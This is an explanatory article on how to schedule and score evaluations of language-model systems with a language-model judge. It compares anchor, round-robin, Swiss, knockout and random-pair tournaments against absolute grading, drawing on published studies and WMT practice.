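Whether an anchor is middling depends on the systems in the contest. An anchor that suits a mixed field will lose nearly every match against leading systems, so the organiser has to choose a stronger one for a contest between them.

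Other leaderboards can help rule out the strongest and weakest systems as anchors, and a pilot can test the remaining candidates. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that ten inputs were enough to identify the worst anchors reliably. Testing three candidates against a field of 22 on ten inputs takes 600 matches, compared with 15,750 for the main run.

Using several anchors also helps, but less than choosing a good one. With DeepSeek-V3, a single random anchor averaged a τ of about 0.92 with the round-robin in this experiment, and agreement rose gradually with more anchors. This total increase was smaller than the difference in τ between using a random anchor and using the strongest system, which many benchmarks would have picked as the anchor.

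Xu and colleagues had already found that rankings depend on the anchor. They used each of 20 systems in turn as the anchor, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the systems had the same rank in all 20 lists, and on average 61% had the same rank in any two lists. Exact agreement is a strict test, since moving one system from last to first shifts all the others by a place.

They also compared their round-robin with AlpacaEval, which uses an early version of GPT-4-Turbo as its anchor. With both corrected for length, AlpacaEval's ranking had a τ of 0.821 with Chatbot Arena's (17 of 190 pairs reversed), and the round-robin's had a τ of 0.863 (13 reversed). Without the correction, the figures were 0.632 (35 reversed) and 0.684 (30 reversed). The round-robin needed ten times as much judging to put four or five more pairs in the human order, while the length correction put 17 or 18 more in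 that order.

AlpacaEval's anchor ranked second of 20 in the uncorrected round-robin, so by the later findings it was a poor choice. A mid-ranked anchor might have closed some of the gap without extra comparisons.

### Why agreement with people varies so much

The two studies found very different levels of agreement between a full round-robin and human votes. Xu and colleagues reached a τ of 0.863. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used newer systems and mostly newer judges, but reached only 0.333 to 0.514. Even their best judge put about a quarter of the pairs in the opposite order from Arena's voters.

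Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of systems. The earlier systems ranged from Vicuna-13B, an early open model, to GPT-4o, and the Arena ratings of these two were 202 points apart. The later study picked 22 systems of roughly one generation, many of them close in quality, which makes them harder to rank.

The same judge can reach a high τ on systems whose ratings are spread widely and a low one on systems whose ratings are close together. *JudgeArena* (2026) used a language model to re-judge 2,000 Arena matches between 20 systems, and the resulting ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 54 Elo points per system. If such errors are independent and normally distributed, this judge would rank two systems in the wrong order about 2% of the time when they are 200 points apart, and about 42% of the time when they are 20 points apart.

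Length is another cause. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe no correction for it, so the fairer comparison is with the earlier study's uncorrected τ of 0.684. Two thirds of their inputs were difficult questions about subjects such as programming and mathematics, whereas Arena's overall ranking covers whatever visitors ask. Their number of matches also allows only one presentation order per pair. Finally, the human ranking is uncertain for nearly level systems, which limits how closely any judge can agree with it.

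A low τ in one study and a high τ in another therefore don't show which schedule is better. To find out, the organiser has to compare the schedules using the same systems, inputs, judge and human ranking.

### Placing a newcomer

A leaderboard with 20 systems needs 20 more pairings per newcomer to remain a full round-robin, where a pairing means that two systems meet once on every input. But after a few pairings the newcomer's approximate level is clear, and matches against much stronger or weaker systems add little. Xu and colleagues use this in a method they call Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM:

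1. Pick one of the ranked systems at random and compare the newcomer with it on every input.
2. Fit the Bradley–Terry ratings again with the new results included.
3. Among the systems that the newcomer hasn't met, find the one with the closest rating, and compare the two on every input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the newcomer has met log₂ s opponents, rounded up, where s is the number of systems already ranked.

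Since log₂ 20 is 4.3, a newcomer to a list of 20 meets five opponents.

Suppose the first opponent is rated 1500 and the newcomer takes 64% of the points, which implies a rating of about 1600. The remaining system closest to 1600 is rated 1590, and the newcomer takes 45% of the points against it. With the other ratings held fixed, the rating that best fits both results is about 1577, so the third opponent is the remaining system closest to 1577. The newcomer is soon compared only with its likely neighbours in the ranking, whose order is hardest to determine.

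The method can also build a whole ranking by starting with one system and adding the others in random order. Twenty systems then take 65 pairings instead of 190, and a hundred take 567 instead of 4,950. Xu and colleagues drew 2,000 random groups of systems for each group size. On average, the SWIM rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost exactly as well as the full round-robin's did, and both agreed better than AlpacaEval's. They ran this test without length control, on the wide range of systems described above, so it doesn't establish how well the method orders 20 systems of similar quality.

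*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) places each new system in the ranked list by binary search. The new system first plays the system in the middle of the list. If it wins more of their matches, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half, again starting from the middle. A list of 20 has 21 possible places, so the search takes at most five pairings. The new system then plays its closest neighbours, for example two above and two below. If that changes its place, it plays its new neighbours, and this repeats until the order stops changing.

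A binary search uses only the winner of each pairing, while SWIM also uses the margin. One unlucky result can send a new system into the wrong half of the list, but the harm is usually small because unlucky results happen mostly against opponents of similar strength. A new system that narrowly loses to a slightly weaker one can still finish just below it. A large error requires an upset against an opponent far away in the ranking, and the matches with neighbours may correct it.

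With 66 systems, the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.974 with Chatbot Arena's. The schedule was only part of the reason. Every system also judged matches between others, with more weight given to the stronger systems' verdicts, and Yin and colleagues kept the questions whose individual rankings were closest to the average. The systems probably also varied widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Using every system as a judge also takes a lot of computation, because each comparison needs dozens of verdicts.

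### Swiss rounds

In a Swiss tournament, every system normally plays in every round, and the organiser pairs systems that have the same score so far. In the second round, the first-round winners play each other, as do the losers. If an odd number of systems have the same score, one of them plays a system from a neighbouring score group or sits out the round, which is called a bye. Two systems normally play each other only once.

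Twenty systems form ten pairings per round. If no pairing is tied, five rounds leave at most one unbeaten system. That takes 50 pairings, about a quarter as many as a round-robin. The format needs fewer matches because it avoids one-sided ones, which are less informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a match gives about the gap between two systems is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the favourite's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for equal systems and 0.09 when the favourite has a 90% chance, so a match between equals gives nearly three times as much information.

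The organiser should rank the systems by fitted ratings rather than Swiss points, because opponents differ in strength and many systems have equal points after only five rounds.

Each round has to finish before the next can start. Requests sent at the discounted rate can take up to eight hours, so five rounds could take 40 hours, while a round-robin or an anchor schedule can be sent as a single batch.

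A Swiss format doesn't always reduce the amount of judging. In *LLM Swiss Round*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one to combine benchmarks without choosing weights for them. They ranked 29 systems by simulating Swiss tournaments 100,000 times, with a different benchmark deciding each round. Some versions removed low-scoring systems after each round. A bye earned no points, because they wanted the score to count only wins. They already had the systems' scores on all 38 benchmarks, so the simulation needed no new comparisons. Their results therefore don't show how accurately a few Swiss rounds would reproduce a round-robin between text generators.

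### Knockouts and double elimination

A knockout removes the loser of each match, as Llull's later method did. Finding a winner among M systems takes M − 1 matches, the same number as with an anchor.

A single bracket, in which each pairing uses all the inputs, is a reasonable way to find the best system but ranks the rest poorly. In a random bracket of 16 where the better system always wins, the second-best system misses the final if it is in the same half as the best, which has a probability of 7/15, or about 47%. Eight systems also lose in the first round, and the bracket gives no basis for ranking them against each other. Organisers can seed the bracket by placing the favourites in different parts of it, but this requires a rough ranking beforehand.

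Errors are also hard to undo. If the better system wins each pairing with 90% probability, the best of 16 systems wins all four of its pairings 66% of the time.

Drawing a new random bracket for every input avoids most of these problems. Son and colleagues (2025) propose such a schedule in *Arena-Lite*, an EMNLP paper. With 20 systems, each input takes 19 matches, and over hundreds of inputs almost every pair meets. A fitted rating then combines all the results. Son and colleagues report more reliable rankings than with an anchor, using the same number of comparisons or fewer. One reason is that an anchor takes part in every match, so each of the other systems plays only once per input, compared with an average of 1.9 times in a bracket.

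Knockout brackets give more matches to the systems that win. In a bracket of 16, the winner plays four times and half the systems play only once, so the ratings are less precise for low-ranked systems. Brackets can also understate large gaps. A weak system reaches a later round mainly on inputs where its answer is unusually good, so a strong opponent in that round faces a better answer than the weak system normally writes. Fitted ratings don't allow for this. The effect probably compresses the ratings more than it changes their order, so the gaps between ratings are only approximate.

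Some research uses knockouts to rank single texts rather than systems. In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) ran a knockout among the answers to each question. The judge graded both answers in every match, the one with the higher grade advanced, and each answer's final score was the average of its grades. With three older Llama models as judges, these scores usually agreed better with human grades than scores given to each answer alone. But with the largest judge, the correlation for translations fell from 0.397 to 0.268. The experiment tests whether a judge grades an answer better by comparing it with several others, and doesn't measure how well a knockout ranks systems.

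In double elimination, a system's first loss moves it to a second bracket, and its second loss removes it. All but the winner lose twice and the winner loses at most once, so M systems need 2M − 2 or 2M − 1 pairings, which is 38 or 39 for 20 systems. A second-best system that loses to the best one early can still reach the final. The lower places remain approximate because several systems leave in the same round.

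Double elimination can be a sensible compromise when the judges are human, as in the IWSLT campaign of 2012, and the main aim is to find the best systems. With a language-model judge, an organiser who can run 38 pairings would usually learn more about the whole field by spreading them evenly.

### Random pairs with a fitted rating

The organiser can also draw pairs at random and fit ratings to the results. The pairs must connect all the systems. If A meets only B, and C meets only D, the results can't show whether A is better than C. Connecting n systems takes at least n − 1 pairings, and an anchor schedule is one way to connect them.

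The pattern of pairings also affects precision. The table shows the variance of the estimated gap between two of 20 systems, relative to the variance after a single direct pairing. The calculation assumes that the systems are about equally strong and that errors in different matches are independent.

| Schedule | Pairings | Variance of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chain (first meets second, second meets third, and so on) | 19 | up to 19 |
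| Anchor | 19 | 2 between two systems other than the anchor |
| Five random opponents each | 50 | about 0.45 on average |
| Full round-robin | 190 | 0.1 |

In the chain, the estimated gap between the first and last systems is the sum of 19 estimated gaps, and their errors add up. With an anchor, the gap between any two of the other systems is calculated from two estimated gaps. In the round-robin, A and B can be compared both directly and through 18 shared opponents.

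A better version of the random schedule draws new pairs for every input. The organiser can split 20 systems into ten random pairs on each input, so that each system plays once. On the assumptions above, the variance of a gap is then 1.9, slightly lower than with an anchor, and each input needs ten matches instead of the anchor's 19. This calculation leaves out one advantage of the anchor, which is that A and B face the same rival answer on each input.

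The random schedule also uses judgments more efficiently than a full round-robin. On 750 inputs, each system plays 750 matches under the random schedule and 14,250 in the round-robin. With the correlation of 0.2 from the earlier example, those 14,250 matches provide as much evidence as about 3,100 independent ones. The round-robin therefore requires 19 times as much judging for about four times as much evidence.

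The random schedule provides less detail about individual pairs because each pair meets on only about 39 of the 750 inputs. That is too few to reliably detect circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### How few comparisons are enough

In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) had small, now outdated language models compare 16 summaries of each of 100 articles. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 comparisons per article. The researchers drew 48 of these at random and measured how well the resulting ranking agreed with human scores.

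The method of combining the results mattered a great deal. With Llama 2 13B as the judge, Spearman's ρ was 0.393 with all 240 comparisons. With 48, it fell to 0.308 when the researchers ranked summaries by win rate and to 0.331 with the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but only to 0.377 when they also used the judge's probabilities. They treated each probability as a noisy measurement of the gap between two summaries and looked for the scores that best fitted all the measurements. A 95% preference then counts for more than a 55% one, which is useful when each text has only a few matches. Some providers don't reveal these probabilities, so this method can't be used with their models.

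Liusie and colleagues tested judging pairs in only one order and correcting for the judge's average preference for the first position. With few comparisons, this often worked better than judging half as many pairs in both orders. With more comparisons, the two approaches performed about equally well.

For larger collections, the number of comparisons per text matters more than the share of all pairs. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had six open models judge which of two exam questions was harder. Each of several hundred questions was compared with at least 40 others. The researchers then removed comparisons at random and refitted the ratings. For most judges, 10 to 15 comparisons per question gave about 95% of the correlation with the questions' real difficulty that the full set gave. For the best judge on one of the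 two exams, the correlation was 0.384 with five comparisons per question, 0.412 with ten and 0.424 with 40.

On the other exam, more comparisons didn't help the weakest of the six judges, whose correlation was about 0.06 with either five or 40 comparisons per question.

These numbers don't apply directly to systems, because an exam question is the same text in every comparison, while a system writes a different answer to each input and may do well on one and badly on the next. Ten matches on ten inputs would provide very little evidence about two good systems, so random pairing mainly reduces the number of matches per input, not the number of inputs.

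### Choosing the most useful pairs

A program can choose each pair based on earlier comparisons instead of drawing pairs at random. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014) brought this idea to machine translation in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They adapted TrueSkill, a rating method from online games that records both a player's estimated skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. By sampling some pairs of systems more often than others, they needed significantly fewer human judgments to rank the systems. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* applies a similar principle to language-model arenas, using the variance of the estimated abilities to choose the next pair.

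Under a simple rule from Liusie and colleagues, the program compares at each step the two texts whose estimated gap is most uncertain. It can calculate this uncertainty from the list of earlier pairs without knowing which text won, so it can choose all the pairs in advance and have them judged in one batch. A more elaborate version multiplies the uncertainty by p(1 − p), the same quantity that favours close matches in Swiss rounds, but the program then has to wait for the results and refit the scores at every step.

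With 48 comparisons per article, choosing pairs by the simple rule instead of at random raised Spearman's ρ by roughly 0.005 on average when the scores used the judge's probabilities, and by up to about 0.02 for rankings by win rate. The advantage disappeared as the number of comparisons grew. These results are again for texts rather than systems, but they suggest that an organiser loses little by drawing pairs at random, provided that every system plays equally often and a fitted rating combines the results.

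Adaptive selection is more useful on a permanent leaderboard, where most ratings are well established and only the new system's is uncertain. For a single contest, a full round-robin is the simplest choice when there are few systems or the organiser wants to examine every pair. With more systems, comparing random pairs on many inputs is a good default.

The table compares the schedules for 20 systems, with one presentation order per match.

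| Schedule | Matches per input | Matches on 500 inputs | To add a 21st system, per input | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full round-robin | 190 | 95,000 | 20 | none |
| SWIM | 65 | 32,500 | 5 | most pairs never meet |
| Five Swiss rounds | 50 | 25,000 | new tournament | rounds must run one after another |
| Double elimination | 38 or 39 | 19,000 or 19,500 | new tournament | lower places are rough |
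| Anchor | 19 | 9,500 | 1 | ranking depends on the anchor |
| One knockout for all inputs | 19 | 9,500 | new tournament | only the winner is well placed |
| New knockout for each input | 19 | 9,500 | new brackets | weaker systems play less |
| Ten random pairs for each input | 10 | 5,000 | 1 or more | few matches for any one pair |

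## Tournaments and absolute scores compared

The shorter schedules leave out some matches, and absolute scoring uses none. The judge grades each answer alone, and the organiser ranks the systems by their average grades. For 22 systems and 750 inputs, this takes 16,500 gradings, compared with 173,250 matches in a full round-robin, and each further system adds only 750 gradings. Because each match has two answers, the judge in a full round-robin reads 21 times as many answers as in absolute scoring.

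### What scores and win rates can show

Win rates can't show that every system is bad, because they average 50% in any round-robin. A judge that grades the answers for accuracy can give all of them 1 out of 10.

Win rates also can't show whether a system has improved, because its rivals change too. Suppose A, B and C are equally good in January, and all three have new versions by June. The new A would win 60% of its matches against the old A (odds of 1.5 to 1), while the new B and C would each win 75% against their old versions (3 to 1). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the new B and C are twice as strong as the new A, so A wins only a third of its matches against them, down from half in January. The table adds invented scores on a ten-point scale.

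| | Score in January | Win rate in January | Score in June | Win rate in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6.0 | 50% | 6.6 | 33% |
| **B** | 6.0 | 50% | 7.2 | 58% |
| **C** | 6.0 | 50% | 7.2 | 58% |

A has improved, but its win rate has fallen by 17 percentage points because B and C improved more. If the organiser centres the ratings on 1500 in both months, A's rating falls from 1500 to 1420.

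An organiser who prefers a tournament can measure improvement between tournaments by entering an old system again. If January's version of system A also competes in June, and the new version scores 60% against it, A has improved. A fixed set of answers of known quality serves the same purpose. Zhong and colleagues entered hypotheses drawn from the experts' original documents as an anonymous competitor. This entry finished fourth of 16, so the judge ranked only Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 above the experts' own ideas.

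The main advantage of a match is still the finer distinction it allows, which matters most when the systems are close.

### Keeping the scale fixed

Scores from January and June are comparable only if a 7 means the same in both months, and a new grading prompt can change what a 7 means. In an experiment from *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS judges graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems under different prompts. The prompts changed the scale of the scores, but the rankings of the solutions still correlated above 0.9. Each score was an average of 64 gradings, so rankings based on single gradings would probably correlate less.

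A new judge may also be stricter or more lenient than the old one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how severely language models graded exam essays. It found that severity matters when the grades are used as absolute values, but it couldn't show that correcting for severity changed which judges performed best.

Even with one judge and one prompt, the scoring scale can differ between kinds of answers. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports large shifts in scores between languages. Within a language, judges still gave the better of two answers at least as high a score in most cases, and how often each judge did so varied little between languages. Scores can therefore be used to compare two systems that answer the same Russian inputs, but not one system's average in Russian with another's in English.

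The safest way to measure progress is to store January's answers and grade them again in June, using the same judge and prompt as for June's answers. If January's answers score half a point higher the second time, the grading has become more lenient by about that much.

The organiser can also include answers whose grades are known in advance. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six language-model configurations grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. One answer sheet was empty and another contained the official answers. The empty sheet got zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. This shows that the judges used both ends of the scale correctly, but not that they could distinguish between two good answers that fall between those ends.

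### Scores that bunch together

Judges often use only a small part of the scale, a pattern researchers call score compression. In *You're Hired* (2026), ten candidates all got 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers differed visibly in quality. The two Qwen judges in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* scored most solutions close to 10, while the GPT-OSS judges spread their scores across the scale.

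Compressed scores aren't always the judge's fault. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that scores for reference translations and summaries bunched near the top, but every judge gave lower and more varied scores to the output of real systems. The reference texts had scored high because they were good. An organiser who sees only nines should therefore test the judge on deliberately worse answers before replacing it.

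Zhong and colleagues found that the average scores of their systems differed by less than one point on a five-point scale, while the tournament ratings ranged from about 1290 to 1654. They conclude that the tournament separates systems more finely. That may be true, but these ranges don't prove it, because they are in different units. Testing it requires comparing the size of each gap with its random error.

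A coarse scale can still separate systems if there are enough inputs. Suppose a judge only ever gives 8 or 9. System A gets a 9 on 60% of inputs and system B on 50%, independently of each other. On half of the inputs the two scores are equal, so they can't show which answer is better. But the averages are 8.6 and 8.5, and over 500 inputs the standard error of that 0.1 gap is about 0.03, which makes the gap strong evidence that A scores higher on average. If both systems got a 9 on every input, more inputs wouldn't help.

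One remedy is to use the judge's probabilities instead of only its chosen grade. If P(s) is the probability that the judge gives grade s, the weighted score is

Σ s × P(s) ÷ Σ P(s).

If the judge gives one answer a 10% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 40% of an 8, and another answer 30%, 60% and 10%, both would normally get a 7, the most likely grade. Averaging the grades weighted by their probabilities separates them, with scores of 7.3 and 6.8. Weighting helps less when a judge puts nearly all its probability on one grade, and some providers reveal too few probabilities to calculate the average.

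The organiser can also grade each answer several times and average the grades. When Landesberg (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, two or more answers tied for the top score on 99% of prompts after one grading and on 29% after five. The accuracy of the judge's choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking a tie usually didn't identify the better answer.

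*You're Hired* addressed tied scores by showing the judge up to ten candidates side by side and having it grade them again, with new instructions to give equal scores only to indistinguishable answers. The judge then uses more of the scale, but because it has been told to find differences, it may also report ones that don't matter.

Comparison can look better than scoring simply because it spreads the results out. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that the advantage of comparison came from where the papers' scores fell on the scale, not from their order, and that it disappeared after recalibration. This difference would matter to a conference that accepts every paper above a fixed score, but it wouldn't change a ranking.

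### Studies that tried both methods

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues had both humans and GPT-4 judge systems by star ratings and by pairwise comparisons. The two human rankings agreed closely. GPT-4's ranking agreed better with the human ranking on stars (Spearman's ρ = 0.949) than on pairs (0.902), which suggests that GPT-4 was better used for absolute scoring.

The difference is small, however. The Kendall's τ values are 0.839 and 0.787, which means that about five and seven of the 66 pairs among the 12 systems, respectively, are in the opposite order. The two sets of human judgments also came from different people. Trained annotators working on site gave the stars, and they were more accurate and consistent than the people who voted on pairs, so GPT-4 may simply have agreed better with the more careful group.

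Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, found a clear advantage in showing the judge two answers together. They collected human grades for pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, such as Argentine and European Spanish, and tested eight language models on 1,766 of the pairs. Each model graded the answers on a five-point scale, either one at a time or both in the same prompt. The researchers then checked whether the model and human grades agreed on which answer in each pair was better, or on whether the two were tied.

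Grading one answer at a time gave the same result as the human grades in 37% to 45% of pairs, compared with 33% for guessing among the three outcomes. Grading both answers together raised agreement to between 50% and 59%, a gain of 10.5 to 18 percentage points per model. The grades themselves were also closer to the human grades.

The experiment didn't require the models to pick a winner, so it doesn't test tournament verdicts directly. It supports a combined method, in which the judge sees two answers together but scores each on an absolute scale. The human annotators also saw both answers together, which may have favoured the models that worked the same way.

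Results on political texts point the other way. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on measuring fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements and grandstanding in speeches to congressional committees. The models either graded each text from 1 to 9 or compared it with an average of 20 to 38 others. The table gives Spearman's ρ between a human ranking and the largest Qwen model's results when its prompt included five examples.

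| Texts | Pairwise comparisons | Probability-weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Campaign advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Committee speeches | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Weighted scores did better than comparisons on all the texts except the survey answers, where the difference was within the margin of error. Unweighted scores did worse than comparisons and bunched on a few numbers. One Llama model, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8.

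Even after weighting, that model's scores stayed close together, though they put the advertisements in nearly the right order. Its rank correlation was therefore high, but the distances between its scores were wrong. This matters to an organiser who wants to report how much better one system is, not only that it is better.

An organiser who already has scores can turn them into a tournament without any new judging. For each input, the system with the higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, a study of counterspeech (replies that argue against hateful messages), Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) compared such converted results with direct verdicts from 12 open models. They measured agreement with experts by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

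When judging the coherence of replies to the same message, Qwen 2.5 72B reached a κ of 0.35 with converted scores and 0.25 with direct comparisons. Mixtral 8×7B reached 0.34 and 0.07. These are among the largest gains for converted scores in the study. The experts had only given scores, which the researchers converted into pairwise results by the same rule, so about half of the expert results were ties. A judge that noticed a small but real difference between two replies would have counted as wrong whenever the experts had given both the same grade.

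Pairwise results derived from absolute scores can't form a cycle on a single input, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the scores already put the answers in order. Cycles can still appear when the results are totalled across inputs.

### Winners among equally scored answers

If a judge gives two answers the same score but picks one when it compares them, either the scores missed a real difference or the preference doesn't reflect one. This problem arises in Yagubyan's experiment on repeated verdicts, where the two judges also graded each question's two answers separately. The average gap in scores was 0.19 points out of 10 with one judge and 0.36 with the other, yet on the median question, at least 94% of each judge's comparisons had the same result.

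Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can exaggerate weak or non-existent differences. But the absolute scores may have missed a real difference, because the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4, near the top of the scale. The experiment had no human judgments, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Landesberg's reference scores help to settle this for another judge, GPT-5. It gave equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs where one had a higher reference score. When it compared the same answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of the pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. GPT-5 could therefore detect a difference in most of the pairs it had scored as ties. The test left out pairs with equal reference scores, so it doesn't rule out that GPT-5 also picks winners between equally good answers.

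### Choosing the best of four answers

Landesberg's main question was whether a judge can choose the best of several answers to one prompt. A company might generate four answers to each request and send the user only the one its judge prefers. The study measures success by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) ÷ (quality of the best answers − quality of random choices).

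Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.7425, and a perfect judge always gets 0.90. If a judge's choices average 0.79 over many such prompts, its recovery is 0.0475/0.1575, or 30%. A recovery of zero means that the judge does only as well as random choice. A judge that always picked the second-best answer here would have a negative recovery, because 0.70 is below the random average.

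| Test | Judge | Recovery with scores | Recovery with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, 3,741 prompts, some pairs missing | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of four, 100 prompts, full round-robin | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of four, 40 prompts, full round-robin | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the largest test, comparisons recovered almost three times as much as scores did. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. It gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs, but declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared them directly. The 7,000 pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raised the recovery figures for both methods.

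The audit with full round-robins had the opposite result. Scoring recovered more with both judges, and it used 42% as many tokens as the round-robins with GPT-4.1-mini and 49% as many with GPT-5. It used fewer tokens because scoring four answers takes four calls with one answer each, while a round-robin takes six calls with two answers each.

The difference in recovery is less certain. With both judges, using four of the six comparisons recovered slightly more than using all six, which suggests that chance had a large effect with so few prompts. GPT-5's recovery with scores was 79.8% in this audit but only about 21% in the larger tests, a gap too large to treat the two figures as measuring the same ability. The judge made only six calls for six pairs, so it compared each pair in one order, and position bias could change individual results.

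The audit still shows that running every match doesn't guarantee a better choice. But it compared answers to single prompts, where errors can't average out as they do when ranking systems over many prompts.

### Why the studies disagree

The first thing to check is whether the judge has a standard to grade against. Lin tested how much this matters by removing parts of the marking instructions. A judge with the official answer but no detailed criteria was as reliable as one with both, where reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Reliability fell most on questions the judge couldn't solve on its own.

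*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found a similar benefit. Scores from 11 open models matched human preferences in an average of 73.6% of pairs when the models had a reference answer and 67.8% when they didn't. In the MENLO experiment, detailed grading criteria improved preference accuracy by 2.5 percentage points when the models graded one answer at a time, but by only about one point when they saw two. Seeing a second answer seems to give a model some of the guidance it lacks when it sees only one.

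Stronger judges can also make scoring more useful. In Landesberg's test of five judges on 500 prompts, recovery with scores ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. A judge's strength may matter much less when it has an official answer to check against. Lin's most expensive judges, including Claude Opus 5, were no more reliable than the cheapest ones.

Essays remained difficult to separate by grade even with detailed criteria. In Lin's experiment, the average grades of the six writers' essays differed by no more than 4% of full marks. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. A tournament on the same essays would probably have produced an order, but checking whether that order was meaningful would have required human readers.

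How the human judgments were collected also affects the comparison. In Alali and colleagues' study, the experts gave scores, and scoring did better. In MENLO, the annotators saw two answers together, and the judges that also did so were more successful. Licht and colleagues' result is more convincing in this respect, because weighted scores matched the human ranking best even though that ranking came from pairwise comparisons.

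Finally, most of these studies rank texts, not systems. When a judge gives two answers to one question the same score, those answers are left unranked, but the scores on the other 499 questions may still show which system is better. Of the studies that used both methods, only those by Zhang and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues ranked systems, so there is little direct evidence that a tournament orders systems better than well-designed scoring does.

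### WMT's move to absolute scores

Machine-translation researchers moved from pairwise comparisons to absolute scores before language-model arenas made comparisons popular again. WMT tried both methods in 2016, and *Results of the WMT16 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and colleagues, 2016) describes how they worked.

In the older method, relative ranking, assessors ranked five translations at a time, and TrueSkill turned their rankings into ratings. In the new method, direct assessment, crowd workers graded one translation at a time on how well it kept the meaning. To correct for strict and lenient workers, the organisers standardised each worker's grades by subtracting that worker's average and dividing by their standard deviation. A 90 from a worker who averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes +1, and so does a 70 from a worker who averages 50 with a standard deviation of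 20. The organisers then averaged the standardised grades for each translation and each system.

Direct assessment gave every translation a number, so researchers testing automatic measures such as BLEU could use an ordinary correlation instead of a special version of Kendall's τ. They also suspected that assessors found it hard to order five translations at once, as relative ranking required. But relative ranking had assessors compare translations with each other, and direct assessment needed enough workers in each language. In 2016, WMT could find enough only for translations into English and Russian. On single sentences, the two methods' results correlated at between 0.85 and 0.99, depending on the language.

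Standardised grades are no longer fully absolute. If a worker sees only bad translations, their grades still average zero after standardisation, so the organiser has to keep the original grades to see when all the systems are poor.

WMT made direct assessment its main method in 2017 and later refined it. In 2024 and 2025, the main contest used error span annotation for most language pairs. In this method, an assessor marks the faulty parts of a translation, labels each error as minor or major, and then grades the whole translation from 0 to 100. The assessor can base the grade on the marked errors, and developers can see what to fix.

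Absolute scoring may suit translation better than open-ended writing, because the assessor can check a translation against its source text. Comparisons are still useful in translation for other purposes, such as choosing between several good translations of one text, as Wu and colleagues did for the 2026 contest.

### Choosing a method or combining both

An organiser can decide in five steps:

1. **State what the result is for.** A decision about whether any system is good enough needs absolute scores. So does a record of progress, unless old systems compete again. To choose between a few close systems, comparisons are usually the better starting point.
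2. **Look for a standard.** If the inputs have official answers, or an expert can write them, give them to the judge and try scoring first. Without them, write specific criteria.
3. **Run a pilot with both methods.** Four systems and 50 inputs take 200 gradings, or 600 comparisons in both orders. Choose at least two systems that are likely to be close, and have people judge some of the same answers.
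4. **Check whether the scores separate the close systems.** If they bunch, use weighted or repeated grades, or have the judge grade two answers together. If they still bunch while direct comparisons agree with people, run a tournament.
5. **If both the level and the order matter, score every system and run a tournament only among the leaders.**

The pilot should measure how well the judge separates answers to the same input. Landesberg found that GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 after removing differences between prompts. Some prompts had poor answers from every system, and the judge could score all of those answers low even if it could not tell which was better. Adding deliberately bad answers raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the good ones.

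The combined method in the last step needs far fewer calls than a full round-robin. With 20 systems and 500 inputs, scoring takes 10,000 calls, and a round-robin among the best five takes another 10,000 in both orders. The total is 20,000, compared with 190,000 for a full round-robin. The organiser should also admit any system whose score isn't clearly below the fifth-place score, since a sixth system adds only 5,000 calls.

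The absolute scores show whether the leading systems are good enough to use and what each does badly, while the tournament determines their order. If the two methods rank a pair of systems differently, the organiser should have people read a sample of the answers on which the methods disagree, rather than average the two rankings. These answers will show whether the scale missed something important or the comparison rewarded something trivial.
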